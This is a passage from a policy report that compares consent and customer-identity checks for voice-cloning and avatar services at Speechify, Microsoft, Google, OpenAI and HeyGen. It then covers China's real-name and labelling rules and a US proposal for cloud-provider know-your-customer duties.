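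The federation also accuses Speechify of deception, a claim that depends less on what identity checks cost. Someone asked to read a script aloud would naturally assume that the software was comparing the recording with the script. If it was not, Speechify was showing users a safeguard it did not have. A regulator could act on this without deciding how much vetting the law requires, because the charge concerns what the company led people to believe. But the remedy might leave the public no better protected, since a company can end the deception by removing the script.

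The complaint cites Consumer Reports' 2025 study as proof that Speechify knew about the weakness, and says the company never answered Consumer Reports' questions. It also anticipates a defence under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The federation's announcement contains no reply from Speechify. Regulators do not have to act on such a complaint.

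### Speechify's consent challenge

Until 2026, a business that cloned a voice through Speechify's API sent the speaker's full name and email address as proof of consent. On 13 August that year, Speechify announced that it would stop accepting this, and on 23 September it switched the old method off for every customer. Its standard notice period is 12 months. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the company shortened it because cloning without checking the speaker's agreement "is a safety liability, not just an old shape".

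The replacement has five steps:

1. When the speaker is ready to record, the customer's software sends Speechify the speaker's full name and gets back a phrase. The phrase works once, for that customer only, and expires quickly.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud while the customer records it.
3. The customer sends Speechify this recording along with the sample of the voice to be cloned. Speechify transcribes the recording and rejects it if the words don't match the phrase.
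4. Speechify compares the speaker with the voice in the sample and rejects the request if they differ.
5. If everything matches, Speechify makes the clone and keeps the recording as its consent record.

This closes the gap the federation's testers found in Studio, which accepted the wrong words. A fresh phrase also blocks the method Consumer Reports used against the four weakest products, because an interview posted online will not contain the phrase. It may not stop someone who uses another vendor's tool, as the researchers did in 2024. The guide lists errors for a misread phrase, the wrong speaker and an unusable file, but none for a software-generated recording.

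Speechify announced the change 17 days after the federation filed its complaint. Neither the guide nor the company's list of API changes mentions the complaint, and Speechify may have been working on the check for months, so the dates alone do not show that the complaint led to the change.

Suppose a customer called Larkfield Audio opens an account, enters the name Ruth Ames, and sends a sample of a woman's voice with a recording of the same woman reading the phrase. If the check works as designed, Speechify now knows that the woman took part, that she did so within the last few minutes or so, and that she read the phrase for this customer and not another. Speechify also has a recording to listen to if she later says she never agreed, whereas a typed email address provided none of this evidence.

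Speechify does not know that the woman is called Ruth Ames, because Larkfield supplied the name and the process does not check it against any document. It also can't tell whether she understood what the recording was for, or whether she is an adult. Above all, it has learned nothing about Larkfield, which would pass whether it was an audiobook publisher or a gang that paid a stranger to read a sentence so that it could use her voice for calls from a fake bank. Once the clone exists, Larkfield can have it read scripts that Ruth never sees, as happened with the actor Dan Dewhirst's avatar.

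The new process collects slightly less contact information than the old one because Speechify no longer asks for the speaker's email address. An unverified address was poor evidence of consent, but a genuine one would have let the company tell the speaker that somebody had cloned her voice. Voices that customers cloned before the change still work, including any made with an invented name and email address.

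The challenge covers the API. The developer guide does not extend it to Studio or the reading app, the products the federation tested, so the federation's findings about them may still hold. A fraudster with no programming skills would be more likely to use Studio. If Speechify has not changed Studio, its strongest consent check is on the product such a person is least likely to use.

Speechify's list of API changes from autumn 2026 describes several other controls. Anyone can check a clip for Speechify's watermark without an account, a service the company says it built because a California law requires it. Speechify also refuses voice cloning requests from jurisdictions where it does not offer cloning, based on the location of the server that sends the request, which may be in a different country from the user. However, in late August it opened cloned voices on one of its English models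 to all API customers. They previously had to contact the company for approval, although that may have been to manage demand rather than to vet them.

Speechify has also added an optional "safety identifier" for businesses that, like Larkfield, have customers of their own. The business can attach to each request for speech a code that stands for the end user who made it. If one of Larkfield's users generates scam calls, Speechify can limit or block that person without cutting off the others. Only Larkfield can tell whom the code stands for. Investigators could trace the Biden robocall to Steve Kramer because every phone company in the chain knew who its customer was, but the consent challenge does not require Larkfield to know who its users are.

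## Microsoft, Google and HeyGen: who may use a custom voice or avatar

Speechify's new check tests the speaker but provides almost no information about the customer. Microsoft sells synthetic voices and avatars through its cloud service, Azure. A company that wants to copy a real person's voice or face there must first apply, state its purpose and wait for approval. Google and OpenAI also limit voice cloning to approved customers, while HeyGen offers new users a custom avatar on a free plan.

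### Applying to Microsoft

Microsoft sells three products that copy a person's voice or appearance. Customers train a custom voice on studio recordings. Personal voice needs only a few seconds of speech and can then speak nearly 100 languages. A custom avatar needs at least ten minutes of video, or a photograph for a simpler version.

Microsoft calls its application system Limited Access. Applicants fill in a form for each product and pick an intended use from a list. Microsoft promises a reply within five to ten business days, though some reviews take longer. Only "managed" customers, those who already work with a Microsoft account team, are eligible. Microsoft rejects any form sent from a personal email address, and approval covers only the use the customer picked. Microsoft may later ask customers to verify their information again.

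Customers already using custom voice in June 2022 also had to register and get approval by 30 June 2023 or lose access. Speechify's 2026 change was less strict because it left existing clones working.

Microsoft's process is closer to a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) routine than anything Synthesia, ElevenLabs or Speechify does. Microsoft has a relationship with a known organisation and keeps its stated purpose on file. A front like the International Burke Institute would need an account team before it could copy anyone, which is much harder than opening an account. Paul Carpenter, who made the Biden recording, would probably not have got past the form. But Microsoft's access page does not explain what an account team verifies, and the published grounds for refusal don't include past misconduct, whereas Lingo Telecom must now ask whether a court or agency has found that a business customer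 broke robocall rules.

Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about whether customers must register to use Lite, the trial version of custom voice. The list of restricted features names only the full version, Pro, while the company's transparency note says the whole service requires registration. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card* says customers who want that newer model to copy a voice from a short clip must go through the same application and upload recorded consent.

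### What approved customers may make

Microsoft's transparency note lists nine approved uses for custom voice, four for personal voice and eight for custom avatars, and prohibits all others. Most of the custom voice uses involve a fictional brand or character. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, for example, describes how Warner Bros. used the technology to recreate Bugs Bunny. Customers may make public announcements about traffic or weather but not news.

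The strictest limits apply to personal voice. If a customer builds it into an app, the voice may not read open-ended text or anything the app's users write, and those users must not be able to publish or share the audio. A cloned voice limited to a game character's lines, for example, is of little use to a scammer who wants to impersonate someone's grandson on the phone.

Microsoft's customers can use stock avatars and ready-made voices without registering for approval, so whoever made the Wolf News videos would not have had to apply. Synthesia, by contrast, has its tightest content rules on stock avatars. According to Farley, who writes for Synthesia's help centre, a script may not qualify for one if it includes medical, legal, financial, news or political information. Synthesia's rules protect its actors, while Microsoft's mainly protect people from being copied. The Venezuelan journalists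 who used avatars to hide from the authorities would apparently have had an easier time at Microsoft, where they could have picked a stock presenter and told viewers it was artificial, as they did anyway.

Customers who use stock avatars still have to follow Microsoft's code of conduct. The current version, dated April 2025, requires customers to disclose that voices and images are synthetic, so that nobody takes them for a real person. It also forbids simulating the voice or image of politicians and government officials, even with their consent. This ban is simpler to apply than ElevenLabs' policy at the time of the Biden robocall, which allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody. The ban also stops a candidate who has lost her voice from using a copy of it.

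Microsoft's code has become less specific about politics. Its *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, which the company replaced in February 2025, prohibited using synthetic speech to "disguise policy positions or political ideologies" or to lend authority to political, health or financial content. It also banned all unsolicited phone calls. The new code, which concentrates on deception, bans deceptive content about elections and mentions unsolicited calls only as one method of harmful deception. A reviewer could have refused the Burkina Faso script under the old wording because an invented American was lending credibility to a political cause. Now the reviewer would have to decide that the video was deceptive, which is the judgement Synthesia's chief executive found difficult.

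Microsoft has also softened the penalty for violators, who "will lose access" under the old code but "may" lose it under the new one, at Microsoft's sole discretion.

Microsoft watermarks personal voices and avatar videos, and adds C2PA provenance metadata to the videos. It lets only approved users detect the watermarks, and they have to write to the company for access. A fact-checker with a suspicious clip therefore can't simply upload it, whereas ElevenLabs and Speechify allow this.

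### The recorded statement

Microsoft requires a recorded statement from the person whose voice a customer wants to copy. In Microsoft's English text for personal voice, speakers give their first and last names, name the company, and acknowledge that it will use recordings of them "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The code of conduct describes the statement as a technical control because Microsoft can compare it with the training audio to confirm that both contain the same voice. For a custom avatar, the person must also be filmed reading a statement that covers their image, according to Microsoft's *How to create a custom text to speech avatar*.

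Naming the customer fixes one weakness in Speechify's check. If Larkfield Audio used Microsoft's service, Ruth Ames would have to say both her own name and Larkfield's. She could still lie about her name, and a gang could invent a company, but the recording would show whom she thought she was dealing with. Speechify's one-time phrase is better against impostors, because Microsoft's wording is public and an impostor has time to prepare a fake recording with another vendor's cloning tool.

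The one large exception to the statement is Microsoft's video translation service, which can copy every speaker in a film so that they appear to speak another language. The transparency note does not require customers to submit separate audio consent for this, but they must keep sole control over the voices. The exception makes sense for dubbing, since a studio translating an old interview may be unable to find everyone in it. But the service starts from footage of real people speaking, as Operation Overload did when it made academics appear to say things they had not said. For these clones, Microsoft relies on having vetted the customer.

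It also relies on customers to vet their own users. A business that lets outsiders clone their voices in its app must reject old recordings, give each speaker a new script every time and let people withdraw their voices at any time. Its terms must limit each user to their own voice. The code also tells businesses to look for fraud when users open accounts. These rules cover the gap that Speechify leaves when it doesn't know who Larkfield's users are, but they depend on the business to carry them out, much as Lingo depended on Life Corporation to check who was using its phone lines.

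### Google's allowlist

Google has restricted custom voices since before a voice could be cloned in seconds. For an earlier product, Google Cloud told customers to contact a sales representative, who would start an evaluation of how they planned to use the voice. The voice actor then had to record a sentence that Google chose.

Google's newer tool, Instant Custom Voice, needs ten seconds of audio. Warren Barkley, a product director at Google Cloud, announced in April 2025 that it was available through an allowlist of approved customers. Barkley (2025) writes in *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models* that Google checks "rigorously" that an applicant has permission to use the voice. He does not explain what evidence Google accepts or list permitted uses, as Microsoft does.

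A December 2025 version of Google Cloud's technical instructions, *Chirp 3*, requires two recordings of up to ten seconds each. One is a sample of the voice. In the other, the speaker says, "I am the owner of this voice", and consents to Google creating a synthetic model of it. Customers cannot change this statement, which names neither the speaker nor the customer. A recording made for one customer would therefore sound equally valid if another submitted it, which makes Google more reliant on its allowlist.

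Google returns the clone as a string of text, which the customer stores and sends back with each request for speech. Several devices can use the same string at once, and customers can make as many strings as they like, at up to ten a minute. This is convenient for a business whose product gives each user a voice. But because the customer holds the string, a speaker who withdraws consent probably has to rely on the customer to delete it, unless Google can recognise and refuse it.

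Google was unclear about how widely it had released the tool. Barkley called it "generally available through an allowlist", but the instructions published eight months later described it as a private preview in every region. The announcement is also unclear about watermarks. It first includes the speech model among those with Google's invisible SynthID watermark, then omits it from a list of models whose output carries one.

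### OpenAI's Voice Engine and its successors

In March 2024, two months after the Biden robocall, OpenAI had a voice cloning tool ready called Voice Engine, which could copy a speaker from a 15-second sample. OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners and postponed a decision on wider release, citing the risk of misuse in an election year. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also said that a wide release should come with a check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and with a no-go list of prominent people.

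OpenAI now sells custom voices, though it is unclear whether they use Voice Engine's technology. In August 2026, OpenAI still limited them to "eligible customers", who had to contact its sales team. The voice actor reads one of several set consent phrases, and the customer submits that recording and a sample of the voice.

By September, OpenAI also had a second option, open to everyone who uses its API. A customer describes a voice in words and the software invents one, so no recording or consent is needed. Treating the two options differently is a sensible defence against impersonation, because an invented voice isn't meant to copy anyone, but it does nothing about the romance scams that worry Senator Hassan. OpenAI requires customers who use its ready-made voices to tell listeners that they are hearing AI, but an honest customer is much more likely to do that than a fraudster.

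### Open sign-up

HeyGen's free plan includes a custom avatar and requires no credit card, so a new user can start within minutes. HeyGen therefore lacks even the payment trail that ElevenLabs had for Carpenter. It may still check consent or scripts later, but it would depend on those checks much more than Microsoft does because it knows so little about the person who signed up.

xAI, one of the largest AI developers, also applies its stricter rule only to the API, as Speechify does with its consent check. Users can create up to 30 custom voices free on xAI's website, but customers who want to create voices by API need an Enterprise plan. xAI offers cloning only in the United States and excludes Illinois, probably because of that state's strict law on collecting biometric data such as voiceprints. If so, the risk of lawsuits has kept the product out of an entire state, a restriction no vendor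 in this comparison has adopted voluntarily.

### What applications cost

Delay is the most visible drawback. In *Custom Avatar*, a May 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) reported applying for a custom avatar and hearing nothing. A moderator replied the same day that approval typically took one to two weeks and sometimes longer. Seventeen days later, a second moderator added that only managed customers could have the feature and suggested asking the sales team about becoming one. But according to Microsoft's access page, the company was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. One forum post can't show how long most applicants wait, but this applicant waited more than two weeks to learn of a condition that would have ruled them out on the first day.

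Applicants whom Microsoft turns down have little recourse. According to an April 2026 version of Microsoft's access page, they may reapply after addressing the reasons for refusal, but the page mentions no appeal. Microsoft advises them to confirm that they are managed customers and to talk to their account team, but someone refused for not having an account team can do neither. Synthesia lets customers appeal moderation decisions, and enough appeals succeed to show that a vendor's first decision can be wrong.

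These restrictions burden small customers most. Microsoft lists helping people with speech impairments as an approved use, but a person losing their voice to illness can't apply alone from a personal email address. They would need a hospital or company with an account team, whereas ElevenLabs would sell them a clone for $6. A two-person audiobook publisher has the same problem. Most of these applicants are presumably honest, and for now they can go to a vendor with fewer requirements. A law that required every vendor to adopt the managed customer condition would leave hosted cloning to large companies.

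The law could drop that condition and keep the rest. Getting consent alone doesn't take long. Synthesia now lets a customer email a link to a person who has no account. That person completes a short guided process, and the avatar is ready within minutes. At Microsoft, the slow part is reviewing the customer, and a vendor could do a shorter review for someone who wants to clone only their own voice.

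Vendors also face commercial pressure to make custom avatars easier to create. Microsoft opened a portal in January 2025 where customers could build custom avatars themselves, but kept registration and a review of the intended use. In June 2026 it also let customers build avatars from photographs themselves. Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) calls the earlier manual process slow and says that customers can now finish in "hours rather than weeks". It does not mention the application that Microsoft required for photo avatars as recently as February. If that requirement remains, Microsoft has sped up only the production of the avatar.

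Google may be moving in the same direction. In early 2026, The Decoder reported a hidden "Create your voice" button in Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Google may not launch the feature, or could limit it to the same allowlist. Both companies can turn customers away without losing much revenue because cloning is a tiny part of what they sell. HeyGen would find that harder, since avatar subscriptions are its main business.

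The access documents from Microsoft and Google give no figures for applications, refusals or closed accounts, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether the applications mostly stop fraudsters or small businesses. Microsoft came closest to giving a number in the June announcement, when it said the old process had limited avatar creation to "a small number of partners".

### The vendors compared

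The table shows the vendors' rules as of late 2026, though the Google entries and some of Microsoft's are based on 2025 documents. A dash means the point is unconfirmed, not that the vendor has no rule.

| Vendor | Who holds the account | Consent of the person copied | Purpose | Content | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia | No identity check announced; one free video without sign-up | Live video with a passcode | News and politics only on the Enterprise plan, with a custom avatar | Screens every script before generation | Closed 787 accounts in 2025; customers can appeal moderation decisions |
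| ElevenLabs | Payment card for cloning | Spoken prompt for professional clones; ticked box for instant ones | Written approval for government bodies and their suppliers | Blocks clones of listed public figures; looks for political content | Removes voices, bans serious or persistent violators, refers crimes to police |
| Speechify | Email address | One-time phrase on the API; ticked box in Studio when tested | – | Terms say it does not systematically review what users submit | Can block a single user of a business customer |
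| Microsoft | Managed customers only for custom products; open for stock ones | Recorded statement naming speaker and company, except in video translation | Customer picks from an approved list | No politicians, even with consent; customer must disclose AI | May withdraw access at its sole discretion |
| Google | Allowlist for cloning | Fixed spoken sentence | – | Built-in safety filters | – |
| HeyGen | No card on the free plan | – | – | – | – |

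## China: real-name registration for users of generation services

Since 10 January 2023, vendors that serve users in China have had to verify who those users are under the deep synthesis provisions, which China's internet regulator issued with the industry and police ministries. The provisions cover online services that use AI to make text, images, sound or video, including text-to-speech, face swapping and digital characters. By contrast, Microsoft chooses to review customers who want a custom avatar, and HeyGen chooses to include one in its free plan.

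According to *Internet real-name system in China*, the regulator issued rules in February 2015 that already required real-name registration for accounts on blogs, messaging services and discussion forums. The 2023 provisions extended the policy from publishing platforms to the tools people use to make content.

### Who must prove their identity, and how

Article 9 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in the translation published by AGORA, requires generation providers to verify users' real identity through means such as a mobile phone number, an identity card number, an organisation's official registration code or the state's online identity service. Providers must also refuse "information publication services" to anyone they have not verified.

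A phone number is enough to verify a user because Chinese phone companies must register SIM cards under real names. The vendor may never learn the customer's name, only a number that can be traced to it. The vendor therefore relies on the phone company's check, which does not identify a customer who bought the SIM card from somebody else.

The state's identity service can give the vendor even less information. A consultation draft of its rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法（征求意见稿）*, would let anyone with a valid identity document apply for a code that represents them without containing their name. The vendor can then confirm that the customer is a real, identified person without learning who they are, though the state, which runs the service, does know.

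Vendors must verify all users, and the provisions define a user as anyone who uses the service to make, copy, publish or transmit information. A Chinese equivalent of Synthesia's free video without sign-up would therefore probably break the rule, even if the customer posted the file elsewhere. The ban on serving unverified users mentions only publishing, so that ban alone, read narrowly, would allow a vendor to let an unverified customer generate and download a video as long as the vendor did not host it.

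When a company builds its service on another company's technology, the provisions call the supplier a "technical supporter" and require the company providing the service to verify users' identities. If Larkfield Audio, the imaginary business that bought voices from Speechify, ran an app in China, it would have to verify its own users.

Article 9 covers identity but, unlike a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) routine, not purpose. Article 10 adds a kind of monitoring by requiring vendors to review users' inputs and the software's outputs, keep logs, and report illegal or "negative" material to the authorities. Chinese vendors look for forbidden content, whoever the customer is, whereas banks look for activity that doesn't fit the customer. Paul Carpenter would have passed the identity check, so only the content review could have stopped his fake Biden recording.

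### Consent to copying a face or voice

Article 14 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) applies when a service lets users edit biometric information such as faces and voices. The vendor must prompt the user to notify the person whose information is being edited and obtain that person's "separate consent", which means agreement to this particular use rather than to general terms.

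The vendor itself only has to remind the user. A ticked box like the one ElevenLabs uses for instant clones would probably satisfy this duty, and Speechify's one-time phrase goes well beyond it. Article 14 refers only to editing, while Article 15, which requires security assessments of face and voice tools, covers "generating or editing". A vendor could therefore argue that Article 14 does not apply to a clone reading a new script, because nothing is edited.

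Li (2026), in *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, reports that the Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that recreating someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that prohibit creating or distributing a recognisable replica of another person, including a cloned voice, without their consent. Victims facing serious and irreversible harm can ask for an injunction.

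Under the same guidelines, a provider can be liable if someone notifies it of infringing output and it fails to act in time. This rule does little to help the target of a scam call, who doesn't know which vendor to notify.

### Labels, and the records behind unlabelled files

In addition to the identity check, the labelling measures have required vendors to mark the origin of synthetic content since 1 September 2025. According to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), synthetic voices and faces that might mislead the public must carry a visible or audible label, which must remain in downloaded files. Vendors must also write their name or code and a reference number into each file's metadata. The EU's AI Act also requires marking but doesn't tie the mark to a verified customer.

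In China, investigators can in principle trace a clip to a person, provided nobody has stripped its metadata. The metadata identifies the vendor, the reference number can point to an entry in the vendor's logs, and the account behind that entry has a verified phone number. Researchers studying Operation Undercut had no such way to trace the customer.

A customer may ask for output without the visible label, such as an advertising agency that wants a clean shot to edit into a longer film. The vendor can agree if its service agreement makes clear that the customer must label the output and is responsible for how it is used. The vendor must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception covers only labels that people can perceive, so the file should still contain the metadata.

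Six months is long enough for a case like the Biden robocall, which investigators traced within weeks. It would have been too short for the Guardian's investigation of Synthesia's avatars, published in October 2024, which covered videos from early 2023.

Distribution platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label them accordingly. If the metadata is missing but the uploader says the content is synthetic, the platform must warn that it may be synthetic. If the uploader doesn't declare it either but the platform detects signs of generation, the platform must label the content as suspected synthetic. The measures also forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, such as the free website people used to erase Sora's logo from the videos of weeping soldiers.

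Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes the measures as part of a wider shift from reviewing posts after publication to controlling risk when content is generated.

### The 2026 proposals

On 3 April 2026 the regulator published draft measures on "digital virtual humans", a category that covers avatars. The consultation closed on 6 May, after which Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) listed the draft as "processing consultation". It was still a draft on 5 August, when Chen (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, called for its early adoption in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*. Chen praised it for dividing responsibility among technical supporters, vendors, users and platforms, with final responsibility resting on whoever actually controls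 the avatar.

Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026) reports that all virtual human content would need a prominent "digital human" label. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* adds that the rules would ban modeling a person's likeness or voice without explicit consent, and would ban using a digital human to get past facial or voice recognition. The second ban would seem to cover a fraudster who uses one vendor's clone to pass another vendor's consent check.

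CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) explains that the draft would require a vendor that discovers illegal activity to take steps including "dynamic identity verification", a fresh check on who is using the account. This would help against customers who rent or buy verified accounts, but only after the vendor had noticed something wrong.

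The police ministry has drafted a cybercrime law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (NPC Observer, 2026). It would require online services to repeat identity checks when an account shows abnormal activity, and to check more often in places and periods with a lot of cybercrime. It would ban buying, selling or renting online accounts. AI companies would have to detect and block criminal use, keep records of it and report it to the police.

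| Rules | Status | Main effect on avatar and voice vendors | Fines for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | In force since January 2023 | Identity checks, content review, consent prompt | Set by other laws |
| Labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Visible labels, metadata, logs for unlabelled files | Set by other laws |
| Digital human measures | Draft, April 2026 | "Digital human" label, explicit consent, repeat identity checks | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
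| Cybercrime law | Draft, early 2026 | Repeat identity checks, reports to police | Up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000) |

Further rules, on AI that simulates human personality, took effect on 15 July 2026. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that they apply to services offering continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. They do not cover a vendor whose avatars read out training scripts.

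### Enforcement and evidence of effect

Under the deep synthesis provisions, regulators can order a vendor to stop registering users or suspend other services while it removes a serious risk. The provisions refer to other laws for fines. The draft cybercrime law would specifically fine vendors that fail to check identities 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and would fine the responsible managers separately. A person who registered under a false identity could face a fine and, in serious cases, up to 15 days in detention.

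The draft also combines regulatory duties with civil liability to victims, which other countries tend to discuss separately. A company that neglected its identity or prevention duties would be liable, in proportion to its fault, to people who lost money to cybercrime as a result. A fraud victim could cite a skipped identity check as the fault, without having to persuade a court that a careful vendor would have made one.

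China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during the year, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Labels may have come first because an inspector can spot a missing label by looking at a video, but has to open an account or examine a company's records to find a missing identity check.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of Article 9 on fraud. The police ministry's note accompanying the draft law, written more than a decade after the 2015 account rules, still describes cybercrime as frequent and says that criminals make heavy use of illicit SIM cards and accounts. The ministry had reason to stress the problem because it was asking for new powers, and fraud might have been worse without the checks. But its description is consistent with a weakness of any system that accepts a phone number as proof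 of identity, since criminals can buy one from somebody who registered it honestly.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese press reports from April 2026 about people using image generators to edit pictures of identity documents. This is a greater risk for vendors that accept an uploaded photograph than for those that check an ID number against official records.

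There is even less reason to expect the provisions to affect propaganda aimed abroad. They apply to services provided in China, so they would not have reached Synthesia, the British company whose avatars presented the pro-China Wolf News videos. Their ban on fake news would in principle cover an invented news channel made with a Chinese vendor's tools. But the same article forbids content that harms the nation's image, which Wolf News was trying to improve. Foreign investigators would have to ask for help from the Chinese authorities, who would hold the records.

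### The cost to anonymity

Under Article 21, the internet regulator, the telecommunications authorities and the police can all inspect a vendor, which must supply the data and technical help they need. The article requires no court order. Vendors must also report illegal and negative content to the authorities without being asked. The draft cybercrime law would add the state security agencies and oblige network operators to help with decryption.

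Those powers matter because of what Chinese police treat as an offence. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that cyber police punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. The police may or may not have used real-name records to find them. Someone who wanted to mock that official with an avatar would have to verify their identity with a company that reviews the script, keeps a log and reports what it finds. The authorities could then find out who made the video, even though viewers would not know. Many people in that position will decide not to make the video, and those decisions do not appear in any statistics.

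A rule like this could expose journalists in other countries. In Operación Retuit, Venezuelan outlets used AI presenters in 2024 to hide their journalists' faces. If the vendor had to record a journalist's name and give it to the police on request, the state could identify the journalist despite the avatar. A colleague abroad could open the account instead, but then the vendor would have the colleague's name, and the police might know whom that person works with.

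China's provisions also require anyone reposting news made with these tools to take it from recognised news sources, so an underground newsroom could not legally spread its bulletins even if it registered under real names.

### Disclosure only on a court order

Supporters of identity checks can reply that the harm comes from who may see the records. A law could require vendors to verify customers, keep their names private and release one only when a court finds evidence of a crime. This would preserve the main benefit of identity checks. In the robocall investigation, investigators got Steve Kramer's name by subpoenaing a phone company, without having to open every other customer's records.

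The reply is convincing where courts are independent of the government. In Venezuela, where prosecutors brought terrorism charges against journalists, a critic could not count on a judge to refuse the order. The vendor's location then matters a great deal. A British or American company can refuse a request from Caracas unless a court in its own country approves it, but it may have staff, customers or revenue in Venezuela that expose it to pressure. A vendor could reduce that pressure by committing in advance to refuse requests about journalism and political speech.

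Requiring a court order also does not prevent theft. Biometric Update has reported on a breach at the AI company Mercor involving biometrics and images of identity documents, which a deepfake fraudster would want. Vendors could limit this risk by having a separate company check the document and return only a code, so that a thief who broke into the vendor's systems would find scripts without names. China's state identity service has a similar design, which protects customers from careless vendors but leaves the state holding the names of its critics. A version for journalists would need an independent body, preferably in another country, to hold the names.

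China's labelling measures require vendors to keep logs when they leave the visible label off a file. Another country could ask fewer people for their names by letting anyone make a clearly labelled video with a stock or invented avatar, and requiring verified identity only from customers who want the label removed or want to copy a real person. The Venezuelan presenters announced that they were AI-generated, so a label would not have hurt the journalists. HeyGen's watermarked free plan already works roughly like this. However, a propagandist could crop the label out of a free video and never have to give a name.

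## The US cloud proposal: customer identification by computing providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. This is the closest American counterpart to China's real-name duty. Avatar and voice cloning vendors often run their software on servers rented from cloud providers, but the proposal would not require the vendors to identify their own customers.

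### From hackers to AI models

The idea began as a response to hacking. A Russian or Chinese hacker who rents a server in the United States gets an American internet address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks, as The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains. By the time investigators trace an attack to the server, the hacker may have rented another.

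On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. According to the law firm Steptoe, he was acting under a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. Commenters said that providers had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. ElevenLabs asks for roughly the same from customers who clone voices today.

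Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, applied the idea to AI. It borrowed the banks' term "know your customer" and proposed that companies know their cloud, customers and content. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with the customer would have to know who the customer was. This would apply whether the company had developed the model, built an application on it or run the servers. Under that principle, an avatar vendor would identify its own customers.

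President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and to make them ensure that foreign resellers of their services also verified customers' identities. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, combined these instructions with President Trump's earlier ones.

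### What cloud providers would have to do

The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choice. Free trials count. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name, address and the places from which they will use the service
- the means and source of payment
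- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, which the provider would go on recording with the date and time of each visit
- for a company, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it

Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Each provider could check identities through documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not form that belief, it would have to follow written procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account. It would keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

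American customers would not need full verification, but a provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claimed to be American.

Resellers buy computing from a provider and sell it on, so the provider may not know who is using its machines. American resellers would have the same duties as the original provider. An American provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent identification programme, and the provider would have to certify that programme to Commerce every year. If the provider learned that the reseller was not following the programme, and the reseller did not fix the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This is stricter than Lingo Telecom's arrangement with Life Corporation before the Biden robocall, but the original provider would still see the reseller's procedures rather than the customers'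 documents.

Providers would also have 15 days to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce would publish the technical threshold later. Each report would identify the customer, estimate the amount of computation, give the expected training dates and describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft.

Commerce could also restrict accounts from a particular country, or accounts linked to a particular foreign person, if it found a pattern of cyberattacks. A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

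Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification duty if the provider ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. The provider would look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. In deciding whether to approve a programme, Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat information with other companies. Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

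### A propagandist, a vendor and a cloud provider

Suppose a group in Moscow that wants to make fake newscasts opens an account with Pellam Video, an imaginary American-owned avatar vendor that rents its servers from an American cloud provider. The proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with the provider, so the provider's customer is Pellam. Once the provider confirms that Pellam and its owners are American, the rule no longer applies to Pellam's account, and nobody has to identify the group.

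Pellam would have no duty to do so either. The group can choose a face and type a script, but it cannot install software on the servers, so Pellam is not selling infrastructure under the most natural reading of the definition. For the same reason, Pellam is not a reseller. Trump's order also mentions "sub-lessees", but the group rents a finished service from Pellam, not part of a server. The law firm WSGR expected the proposal to affect infrastructure providers most immediately.

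Changing the arrangement changes whom the provider identifies:

| Arrangement | Who identifies whom | Does anyone have to identify the group? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned vendor rents servers | Cloud provider confirms that the vendor is American | No |
| British vendor rents servers | Cloud provider verifies the vendor and the people who own or control it | No |
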